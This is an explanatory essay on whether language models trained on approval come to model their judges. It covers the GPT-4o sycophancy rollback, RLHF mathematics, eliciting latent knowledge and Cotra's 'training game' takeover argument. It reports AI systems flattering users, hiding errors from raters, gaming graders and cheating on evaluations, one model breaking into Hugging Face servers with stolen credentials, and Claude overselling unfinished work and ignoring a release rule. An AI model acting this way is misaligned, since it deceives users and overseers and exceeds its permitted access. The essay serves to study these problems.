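# Do AI systems trained on approval build models of the people who judge them?

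## How AI systems learn from people's judgements

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. Developers train these networks first on a vast body of human writing, and then on judgements of the networks' own answers, some made by people and some by software. This training makes well-judged answers more likely, so a finished model tends to produce answers its judges like. It is much less clear what happens inside the network. It may or may not have formed an internal representation of whoever does the judging. If it has, that representation may lead it to favour pleasing answers over true ones.

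### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model. Users immediately began complaining about flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how one user, as a joke, pitched the chatbot a cafe serving soggy cereal and got an encouraging answer about the plan's potential. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version.

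This behaviour is called sycophancy. A sycophantic model fits its answers to what the user seems to believe or want, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Agreement alone is not sycophancy, since the user's claim may be correct.

Engineers had made several changes to training at once to improve how the model used feedback, memory of earlier chats and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from the same week, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback, which had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The explanation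 is plausible, but OpenAI published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is an estimate.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, people preferred the update and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it felt off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave the A/B results more weight than the team's doubts. The most vocal part of the public hated the update. Restoring an earlier version only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI described that version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic, and the restored version was one of those.

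### From human text to a reward

Training starts with pretraining. The network predicts what comes next at each point in billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to make the next prediction a little better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that this takes weeks or months and produces a "base model".

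A base model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives Llama 3.1 405B Base as an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush, then went on to mention Jeb Bush, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Before anyone rates its answers, a base model has already learned a great deal about how people praise, argue and take offence, because human writing is full of examples.

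Turning such a network into an assistant takes further stages, which developers call post-training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described an early and influential recipe at OpenAI. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them on a set of about 13,000 prompts. This step is supervised fine-tuning. Next the contractors ranked different answers that the models had written to the same prompt. From those rankings, which covered some 33,000 prompts, the team trained a second network to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. That second network is the reward model, and the usual formula for it is short:

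P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. The reward model is a network that takes in the prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. The sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a three-point lead gives it 95%.

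Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts r so that the answers raters chose score higher than the ones they rejected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward. Adding ten points to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another. The formula also has no term for the rater, so a single r has to fit all the raters' comparisons. When raters disagree about a pair of answers, the disagreement can only shrink the gap between the two scores.

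The reward model then stands in for the raters. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a formula for its ideal result, in which an answer's new probability is its old probability times e^(β·r), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β is how hard training pushes towards reward.

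Suppose, for example, that a model can give only a flattering answer or a candid one, that raters prefer the flattering one 60% of the time, and that the model starts out flattering 20% of the time. A 60 to 40 preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.41. With β at 1, training raises the share of flattering answers to about 27%. With β at 5 it reaches about 65%, and with β at 10 about 94%, so a mild preference among raters can become near-constant flattery in the model. This calculation shows how often the model flatters, but not what the network computes to produce its answers.

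RLHF is now only one part of post-training, as Lambert notes. For mathematics and code, developers can often do without raters because a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run the code against a set of tests. Advice and essays have no answer key, so developers increasingly write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have a language model mark an answer on each one. Software then combines the marks into a single reward, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that this method depends strongly on the quality of whatever does the marking.

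*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the model in training evaluated answers itself, guided by rubrics and a small set of human annotations. Because the same network then produces and judges the answers, it is less clear what "a model of its judge" would mean than it was when 40 contractors supplied the judgements.

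### Five kinds of evaluator

"Evaluator", or "judge", can refer to five different things. A user reads an answer and may give it a thumbs up or down. A rater compares or scores answers for training, usually for pay. A reward model predicts raters' choices. A grader is an automated process (tests, a rubric, another model) that scores outputs during training or evaluation. Developers choose which of these signals to use and how much weight to give each, and they decide whether to release the model.

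A model learns about its users and its raters in very different ways. Users often reveal their opinions and level of knowledge in their messages, so a model can infer these during the conversation. Raters normally do not appear in the conversation, so anything a model has learned about their tastes must have come from training, where a rater's opinion reached it as a number from the reward model. An experiment showing that a model registers its user's politics is therefore no evidence that it represents the contractors who once ranked its answers. A model that works out what a test suite checks is also not necessarily doing anything similar with people.

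The judges also want different things. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three public collections of human comparisons between pairs of answers. For each collection, it reports how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers playing the part of a user, 8.6 among real users voting on Chatbot Arena, an open site for comparing models, and 1.5 among annotators from five countries in a project designed to study diverse values.

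The split was sharper where agreement was a mistake. When users made invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the five-country annotators leaned against it by 2.3. The collections contain different conversations as well as different people, and a language model did the scoring of agreeableness, so the contrast does not isolate the judges. (Two other scoring models did find the same overall direction.)

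*Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) found sycophancy in all five of the assistants it examined. It also found that people were more likely to prefer an answer when it matched the user's views, and that both people and reward models sometimes rated a convincingly written sycophantic answer above a correct one. The newer results don't contradict these findings, but theeneral claim that raters like flattery now looks too broad, because it holds only for some raters, on some kinds of question, under some instructions.

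Automated judges can have the same bias for other reasons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using rubrics that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the rubrics played those values down. The effect was modest, and the team had picked those values because they seemed likely to produce it. Values drawn at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

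Shapira and colleagues make a related distinction between sources of error. If an automated checker rewards wrong answers, somebody specified it badly, but a reward model that favours agreement may be reproducing the raters' preferences quite accurately.

### What the answer alone leaves open

Suppose a student pastes a weak essay into a chat window and mentions that it took three weeks, and the model replies that the essay is thoughtful and well argued. The model may have predicted how this particular student would react and praised the essay because that would please them. It may have repeated a habit, formed because praising people's writing earned high scores in training, that now appears whoever is reading. Or it may have been playing a character familiar from human text, the endlessly encouraging tutor, who flatters students. The student sees the same praise in every case. The next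 three sections explain these possibilities in turn.

Since the text does not show which account is right, researchers also look inside the network. As the network processes a message, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. These depend on the text, unlike the network's weights, which stay the same between conversations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations, such as whether the person writing is a beginner or an expert. Probes can also read a model's judgements. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the verdicts that small grading models wrote out with verdicts that probes drew from the same models' internal states.

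But a probe can detect information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers can steer the model: they add a direction to its activations while it runs, such as the direction that separates beginners from experts, and check whether the output changes. If steering towards "expert" turned the praise for the student's essay into criticism, that would be some evidence that the network's representation of its reader had helped to produce the praise.

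## First account: predicting approval requires a model of the judge

On the first account, the model that praised the student's essay had in some sense worked out how the student would react to the praise. People who hold this view usually start from a point about prediction rather than from chatbots or flattery. The judge whose approval earns the reward is sometimes wrong, so a system that can predict the judge's mistakes will get more approval than one that can only tell what is true. They argue that, given enough capability and training, the system will contain a model of its judge and use that model to answer.

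### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the idea its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine a vault that holds a diamond. A camera films the diamond, and an AI system operates defences too complicated for the owner to follow. The system is built around a predictor, a network that takes in the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People judge which predicted videos look good, a second model learns to copy their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video that model rates as good.

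Some actions that pass this test are disasters. A thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens, and the video would look perfect. But the predictor probably couldn't predict that video without representing the picture somewhere in its computation. To extract that information, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, an extra piece of network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell exactly what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in hard cases.

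At least two very different reporters would answer every easy case correctly. One is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points, checks whether it is inside the vault, and reports the result.

The other is the human simulator. It uses only the information a person would have (the earlier video, the actions and the predicted video), works out what a person would conclude from it, and gives that conclusion as its answer. When the thief fools the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe, because the owner would think so. The simulator contains a working model of its judge and does not use the predictor's information that the diamond is gone.

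For a chat assistant, the video corresponds to a question and a draft answer, and the missing diamond corresponds to anything the network represents but the rater can't check, such as a gap in a long proof. Christiano and colleagues wrote that as language models improve, it may get harder to tell whether a model's words express its own beliefs or predict what a person would say. Whether current models represent truths that their answers omit is an empirical question, which a later section takes up.

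### What the training data can separate

Suppose a judge marks answers to 100 questions and is right about 90 of them, while the network represents the correct answer to all 100. A truthful system wins approval on 90 answers, but a human simulator wins it on all 100 because it gives the judge's wrong answer to the other ten questions. Training for approval will therefore favour the simulator.

If developers could find the ten bad questions and train only on the remaining 90, both systems would score 90 out of 90. The simulator would lose its advantage, but the data still wouldn't favour the truthful system.

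Collecting training data without mistakes is hard. Christiano and colleagues consider a training set of a billion judgements, which would need an error rate of about one in a billion to contain no mistakes. They don't regard this as hopeless. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better, train a critic to point out how the person might be wrong, and re-examine the few examples that most influence the result. A system that needed only 10,000 examples could also tolerate a much higher error rate. Their main worry is the tie that remains once the data are clean.

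The simulator's ten-point lead also depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. If the ten errors were random misclicks, no model of the judge could predict them. The best forecast of each verdict would be the correct answer, and the simulator would lose its lead, winning about 90 approvals. In MIRI's *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable". A rater who trusts any answer with a confident tone and a citation makes mistakes that one short rule can capture, and the best predictor of that rater's scores will include the rule. Some people and some reward models prefer well-written sycophantic answers to correct ones, which looks like a regular error of this kind.

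This point applies most directly to a reward model. An assistant trained against one only has to score well, and it could do that without predicting anybody. Elsewhere in the same list, Yudkowsky argues that training hard on an exact measure of success doesn't by itself create an explicit representation of that measure inside the system, which is a reason to doubt that assistants model their raters. For example, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but humans mostly pursue other things. The two points are compatible, since the first is about what best explains the ratings and the second is about what training happens to build. But anyone who uses the first to argue that assistants must model their raters has to address the second.

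Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that no feedback-based training method that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if every piece of feedback during training is correct. Their running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Someone asks it whether the sun was shining. The developers have no record of sunshine, so the reward can depend directly only on things they do observe. An honest agent gives its best guess about the sun, while another agent gives whatever answer the evaluation process would mark as true.

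The theorem rules out only a guarantee, and it doesn't estimate how often training would produce the dishonest agent. It also concerns idealised agents that act optimally under every possible change in their environment, which no real model does. It covers only methods that depend on behaviour alone, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the network's internals.

### Whether simulating a judge costs too much

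If the data don't decide between the two reporters, some other feature of training has to. Many people first think of computation, because simulating a person seems to require a lot of it. The predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, so the direct translator only has to look that up, whereas the simulator must run through a person's reasoning about the video to answer even one simple question. On this view, developers could penalize computation, and training would then favor the direct translator, which is the honest reporter.

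Christiano and colleagues find this remedy more promising than most of the others they consider, and they can't rule out that a cleverly chosen set of hard questions would make it work. But they object that translation can take more computation as the predictor grows. If the predictor represents the world as atoms and someone asks how many people are in the room, the translator has to get from atoms to molecules to bodies to people. The computation needed to simulate a person depends on how complicated that person's picture of the world is, which stays the same as the AI grows. At some point, imitating the person who asked could therefore take less computation than translating.

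They also found a case in which guessing the judge's belief is quicker than finding the truth. A skilled robber tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering has worked, the owner will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the robber goes on to steal it. A reporter trained to save computation could therefore answer "safe" without working out whether the theft happens.

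Language models complicate the argument about how hard it is to learn to simulate a judge, because they learn a lot about people in pretraining. Christiano and colleagues thought it almost inevitable that a reporter trained jointly with a predictor would reuse whatever the predictor had learned about people, although they chose not to rest their case on this. For chat assistants it seems the better reply, since pretraining has already supplied much of what a simulator needs. But pretraining also teaches a network many facts, which makes truthful answers easier to learn in the same way. General reasoning can't settle whether simulating the judge or answering truthfully is easier to learn.

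Christiano and colleagues use a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" tries to describe a coherent situation in which it fails. One such situation, however improbable, is enough to reject the method. They therefore present the human simulator as a possibility they couldn't rule out, not as a forecast. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that even this worst-case version of the problem has a solution.

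In early 2022 the organisation invited outsiders to propose solutions. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, with counterexamples to the main families of ideas. One proposal was that developers might catch a human simulator by checking whether its internal activations help to predict what people do in other situations, since it must contain something like a description of a person. The counterexample is a scrambled simulator, which still imitates the judge but whose model of the judge is useless for any other purpose. This is contrived, and nothing obvious in ordinary training would produce such scrambling, but penalising every detectable model of the judge might.

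Another proposal was to look for abrupt changes in the answers. For example, a robber might put a false picture in front of the camera in each of ten thefts, working twice as fast each time, until the tenth picture goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same event, so a direct translator would describe them in almost the same way, but a human simulator would report nine thefts and then a safe diamond. An abrupt change exactly when the judge can no longer see the theft would be suspicious, but it wouldn't be proof, because the predictor's internal representation might also change abruptly.

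### The training game

Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the vault report, made a more ambitious version of the case a year later in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022). In her scenario, a company called Magma trains a system called Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks, largely through human feedback. She expects that by the end of training Alex would understand that it is a machine-learning model, how its training works and how the people who score it think. She compares Alex to an English student who knows very well how a professor's politics affect the grading.

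Alex wouldn't need any brilliant insight to build a model of its raters. The scores carry information about what raters look for and what they miss. The company would want Alex to be good at machine-learning research, which includes designing training procedures much like the one used to train Alex. The company would probably also teach Alex about its situation deliberately, since that understanding would make it a more useful assistant.

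A system with this knowledge can earn more reward by working around its overseers' blind spots than by being straightforward with them. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". The system makes its behaviour look as good as possible to the evaluators, and knowingly disregards their intentions whenever following them would reduce its reward. She gives the example of the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably score better by keeping quiet or softening the claim. She suggests that modern evaluators must have mistaken convictions too.

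She doubts that the usual fixes are enough. Magma could hire more thoughtful raters, set traps in which lying seems likely to be rewarded, or go back and punish bad behaviour that it had first rewarded. Each of these would improve how Alex behaves day to day. But thoughtful raters have blind spots too, and a system that expects traps has a reason to learn to recognise them. In her view, honesty can at best score as well as the training game, and only if the training data contain no situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty would score higher, as with the 90 clean questions. She suspects that training would still be more likely to produce the training game if the two scored equally, but she doesn't defend that claim.

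Unlike the human simulator, which turns every question into one about what the judge would believe, Alex has its own view of the truth as well as a view of the judge, and chooses whichever would earn more reward. Cotra assumes a system capable of automating scientific research and a developer who takes only the most basic precautions, and even then she isn't confident of her conclusion. When she writes that training "incentivizes" the game, she means that playing it would earn more reward. She also believes that training would find that strategy, but that is a separate claim.

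### Many tasks and one kind of grader

A 2026 essay, *Physics of RL*, tries to explain when reinforcement learning (RL) would produce reward-seeking. A reward-seeking system represents the process that scores it and lets its beliefs about what that process rewards guide its behaviour. A system trained on one task has little need for this, because it can learn which moves score well without representing the scoring. With thousands of different tasks there is more to memorise, and a habit of working out how each will be graded might be useful in all of them.

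The essay turns this idea into a toy mathematical model. The model sorts a system's attempts at each task into those that reason about the grading and those that don't. Either approach can eventually reach a perfect score. Training makes the more successful approach more frequent, and each approach improves as the system uses it. Improvement on one task partly carries over to others.

Varied training can favor thinking about the grader over learning task-specific tricks. Suppose that practice in thinking about the grader adds one unit of skill on the task being practiced and a tenth of a unit on every other task, while practice with a task-specific trick adds one unit on its own task and nothing elsewhere. With a single task, the two improve at the same speed. With 101 tasks trained together, thinking about the grader gains 11 units on each task per round (one from that task and ten from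 the others), while each trick still gains one. In the essay's model, reward-seeking can win even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough. On a plot with logarithmic scales, the boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line.

The result depends on two assumptions: that thinking about the grader gives better results on average, and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as the alternatives. The essay's author calls several of the model's other simplifications unrealistic and proposes measuring the relevant quantities in small, purpose-built language models.

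Readers raised a more awkward problem in the comments, which is that varied training favours general skills, and modelling the grader is only one of them. Arithmetic, for example, also transfers widely and has nothing to do with graders. Modelling the grader may also be a poor candidate if a system has to be good at the task before insight into the grading helps, because its effort might then be better spent on the task. So the toy model shows how training could favour reward-seeking if it had an advantage that nobody has yet shown it to have in general. A later section describes experiments that test the idea more directly by changing what a model believes about its grader.

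### When the judge sees only part of what happened

A judge can also reason flawlessly and still reward the wrong thing, simply by not seeing enough. Leon Lang and colleagues worked out the mathematics of this in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their model, a rater sees an observation, such as a camera feed or a log file, considers what might have produced it, and scores it by the average value of those possibilities. RLHF then trains the system to maximise the value that the rater believes is there. On average, for any way of behaving:

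believed value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Unless the two are equally valuable, the behaviour that looks best to the rater must involve more overestimation of its value, less underestimation, or both, than the behaviour that is truly best. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a behaviour increases both overestimation and the value the rater believes it has.

Suppose a coding agent installs software for a rater who reads only the log and takes a clean log to mean success. A working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0. If the agent leaves error messages visible, it succeeds 80% of the time and the log is clean 80% of the time, so the believed and true values are both 0.8. If it suppresses all error messages, every log is clean, but the agent can no longer see what went wrong and its success rate drops to 70%. The believed value is now 1.0 and the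 true value is 0.7, so the rater overestimates by 0.3 and training will favour the agent that hides its errors.

This agent doesn't have to represent the rater. It may have suppressed messages once by chance, scored well, and gone on doing it. The definition Lang and colleagues use doesn't require any intention to deceive. Their result establishes that training can reward a system for misleading its judge, but a supporter of the first account still has to show that the system misleads the judge by modelling them.

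### Modelling the judge's beliefs openly

The same mathematics suggests a way out, which Lang and colleagues also explore. Developers could build an explicit model of what raters believe, keep it in the training software, and use it to correct the feedback. Ordinary RLHF treats the score of a clean log as the worth of whatever really happened. Suppose instead that the developers know their rater is a little wary, and on seeing a clean log thinks success 90% likely and a hidden failure 10% likely. Then:

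score of a clean log = 0.9 × value of success + 0.1 × value of a hidden failure

Suppose a visible failure is worth 0 and the rater's comparisons put the value of a clean log at 0.9. If the rater believes that 90% of clean logs come from successes and the rest from hidden failures, then success could be worth 1 and a hidden failure 0. But both could also be worth 0.9, in which case hiding errors would be harmless. Developers can't tell from the feedback which is right, even with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs. They need to know something more, for instance that the rater cares whether the software works and doesn't care whether a failure shows up in the log. A hidden failure is then worth 0, the same as a visible one, so success must be worth 1.

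If the rater trusts the log so much that they are certain a clean one means success, their scores contain no information about hidden failures. Lang and colleagues returned to the problem in 2025 to study when this kind of ambiguity remains. In practice, a mistaken model of the rater would also produce mistaken corrections.

Still, the proposal is a good answer to the idea that modelling a judge must work against the truth. Here the model of the judge belongs to the developers, who can inspect it and use it to stop rewarding deception. But the proposal can't ensure that an honest system gets more reward than one that imitates the evaluation process. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues already assumes correct feedback, and even then the two systems can get exactly the same reward.

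## Second account: habits that once pleased a judge, without a model of one

On the second account, the model praised the student's essay out of a habit it learned in training. A judge shaped that habit, but the trained model can repeat it without representing the judge.

### What a reward changes inside a network

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward in reinforcement learning is a signal the training software uses to adjust the network. It strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded behaviour, and that computation may have had nothing to do with reward. Turner thought many people had misunderstood this. Textbooks often describe a learning system as trying to maximise reward, and some people who worried about advanced AI had concluded that a capable enough system would want reward for its own sake.

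Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press updates the robot's network. The network is processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so the update strengthens the connection between seeing rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn what the button does and could then press it itself. But its choices still come from computations about rubbish, and its training hasn't taught it to act in order to get the button pressed.

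The arithmetic bears Turner out, at least for the family of methods he had in mind, called policy gradients. In the simplest version, the model produces an answer and the software then changes the weights by this amount:

change in weights = learning rate × reward × gradient of log P(answer given the prompt)

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the probability of the answer the model just gave. The learning rate is a fixed number that scales each step along the gradient. Reward only multiplies the step, so a high reward makes it longer and a reward of zero cancels it.

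A toy model has a single weight, w. It flatters with probability σ(w) and is candid otherwise. It starts out flattering 20% of the time, which puts w at about −1.39. The learning rate is 1, and a rater gives 1 for flattery and 0 for candour. Each time the model flatters, w rises by one minus the current probability of flattery. The first flattering answer adds 0.8 to w and raises the probability to about 36%. The second raises it to 51% and the third to 63%. Candid answers leave w unchanged.

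One weight can't contain a model of a rater, yet this system is moving toward constant flattery. The rater enters the calculation only as the number 1. A broken sensor that output the same number at the same moments would have trained the same habit.

Real training methods add refinements, such as comparing each reward with an average, and spread the change over billions of weights. If a network that large predicted the rater's reaction as a step toward producing praise, the update would strengthen that prediction too. So the update rule can produce flattery without a model of the judge, but such a model may still form.

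Turner has since given up his original argument that updates early in training could not strengthen thoughts about reward because the system would not have any yet. That is plausible for a robot, but language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, raters and AI systems when reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce systems that prioritize the reward signal, and he points to an Anthropic experiment in which its model Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of some 33,000 trials.

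That prediction concerns an extreme case. Turner's "reward optimizer" would reliably rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward. A chat model could predict what its raters like, and flatter them accordingly, without having anything like that preference. So the 8 trials are weak evidence against the first account.

People also disagree about how widely Turner's argument applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question on an online forum, cites the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show which ones. Turner acknowledged that varied training might favour thinking about reward, much as in the toy model of *Physics of RL*.

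### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one habit to the reward that caused it. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models kept putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. After that model's launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Engineers found that in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

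Training applied this reward only when the model was instructed to be nerdy. But as mentions of goblins increased under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. A model that tracked which judge liked goblins would have gained no reward by mentioning them elsewhere. The spread makes more sense if training simply made the words more likely.

However, the habit still depended on context, since goblins remained much more common under the Nerdy personality. OpenAI also describes a second way the habit may have spread, which is that some of the model's goblin-filled answers ended up among the examples that models were later trained to imitate. GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins even more than its predecessor.

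Mentions of goblins are an easy case because nobody could mistake them for a judgement. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) notes that stock phrases of affirmation and sycophancy often appear together but need different evidence. Counting phrases measures surface language, but establishing sycophancy requires comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. The student's model might open with "What a thoughtful essay" out of habit but reach the verdict that the essay is ready to hand in some other way.

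### Reflexes and the pursuit of reward

The pseudonymous language-model writer nostalgebraist gives the fullest statement of the second account. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* (2026), he described assistants whose characters seemed to become less coherent as the models became more capable. Later, in August 2026, he attributed the incoherence to leftover habits that had presumably earned reward in training and no longer served any purpose.

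He distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex stays the same regardless of evidence in the conversation about whether it will work. A system that pursues reward changes its method as that evidence changes, which usually requires some reasoning.

He illustrates the difference with hacking. Suppose every computer used in training had the same security hole, and exploiting it always helped with the task. A model might learn only the command that exploits the hole and keep typing it at the start of every session, even on machines where it can't work. Its users would find this odd and slightly annoying. A model that had learned to look for holes would try something else when the command failed, and it could break into real systems.

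One test is to change the evidence about what will please the judge and see whether the behaviour adapts. An established version in psychology is outcome devaluation. After a rat learns to press a lever for food, the experimenter makes the food worthless to it, for instance by making it sickening. The rat stops pressing if it was doing so to get the food, but carries on if pressing has become a habit. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes two ways to do this with an AI agent: set the reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless.

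nostalgebraist's main example is a kind of informal devaluation. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model he used regularly, has verbal mannerisms that many people find irritating. A user can tell Fable that a mannerism doesn't work on them. Fable will explain accurately why it doesn't, even supplying correct details that the user never mentioned, and then do it again. If the model had been using the mannerism to please this particular user, that understanding ought to have stopped it. Fable evidently has some representation of the user, but the mannerism doesn't depend on it. He finds the same with Claude Opus models that oversell unfinished work: they readily agree that the user hates this, and go on doing it.

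O'Reilly's *My AI Kept Pushing Me to Ship So I Asked It Why* describes a similar case. A developer had told Claude that every outstanding fix must go into the current software release. Over about six weeks, Claude proposed postponing fixes more than a dozen times. In one message it quoted the rule correctly and still listed items to postpone. A separate Claude session with fresh memory did the same.

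"Reflex" may be too simple a word for this case. When Claude gave up "carry-forward", one of its terms for postponing, it kept postponing under other names, so the habit was more general than a phrase. The developer eventually found an instruction that worked, which told Claude that a reply may end with no further action waiting for the user's approval. The old pattern did not reappear for hundreds of turns of varied work.

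### How the user drops out

nostalgebraist's explanation for this gap between a model's knowledge of its user and its behaviour starts with the person who writes the rubric. Suppose that person believes users feel understood when an assistant acknowledges their feelings. That belief is about people's minds, but the rubric's only criterion is whether the answer acknowledges the user's feelings. A language model acting as judge checks for that, and training then rewards the acknowledgement.

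So the judge scores the behaviour without considering the reason for it. If an irritated user has asked three times for the sympathy to stop, the judge will still award the mark, because its task doesn't include checking whether the sympathy helped. A model trained this way can score well without using information about the user. nostalgebraist admits that he doesn't know what Anthropic's judges look for, and he isn't certain that a judge caused Fable's mannerisms. He takes some support from an experiment, discussed with the evidence on graders, in which Anthropic steered Fable's activations.

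The same chain shows a weakness in his test. A complaint from the user changes the model's evidence about the user, who isn't the training judge. A model that had correctly learned that its judge rewards expressions of sympathy would also keep offering them after the complaint, so its behavior would look the same as that of a model with a reflex.

nostalgebraist sees part of this problem. He points out that a judge who really tried to assess satisfaction would read the complaints in the transcript and mark the answer down, so a model that represented such a judge should stop. That is a good argument against the idea that Fable is picturing a perceptive judge, but it doesn't touch the possibility that Fable is picturing a crude one. To separate an accurate picture of a crude judge from a reflex, an experimenter has to change what the model believes about the judge, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking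 via Contrastive Belief Updates* sets out to do. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* puts the general choice plainly: either find the relevant condition inside the network, or create the changed situation and watch what the model does.

A model that does adapt is also hard to interpret. If the student says that praise is useless and the model turns critical, it may have found a new way to win approval, or it may be doing what the student asked. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that in people, too, the same action can come from habit, a goal or both, which makes its source hard to infer from behaviour. The test is most informative when the model's behaviour doesn't adapt, because then its picture of the user can't be controlling that behaviour.

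### When a task looks graded

nostalgebraist doesn't claim that models run entirely on reflexes. He accepts that they pursue reward, flexibly and sometimes ruthlessly, when a task looks as though somebody will score it at the end. The evaluation organisation METR could not give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a meaningful score on one of its main measures because the model cheated so much. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently in search of the answers. No fixed reflex could do that.

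Yet he writes that in his own daily work, Sol hardly ever cheats. Much of that work consists of open-ended conversations about software design, with no answer key. He suggests that the behaviour depends on the context, much as an adult sitting an exam may fall back on guessing what the examiner wants but not do so at work. In an informal comparison, he had Claude improve its work against a score from a language-model judge, and it optimised the score while neglecting everything else. When he instead gave it the judge's rubric to read as a description of what he wanted, with no score, he much preferred the results.

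One experiment fits this picture fairly well. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* found a direction in the activations of the open model Qwen3.6-27B using pairs of prompts, one stating that software would grade the answer and the other that a human would. Steering along that direction substantially affected violent actions, falsehoods and reward hacking in safety tests. The experimenters are fairly confident of the effect but unsure what it means, because the direction may carry other things the model associates with automated tests, besides any belief about who is judging.

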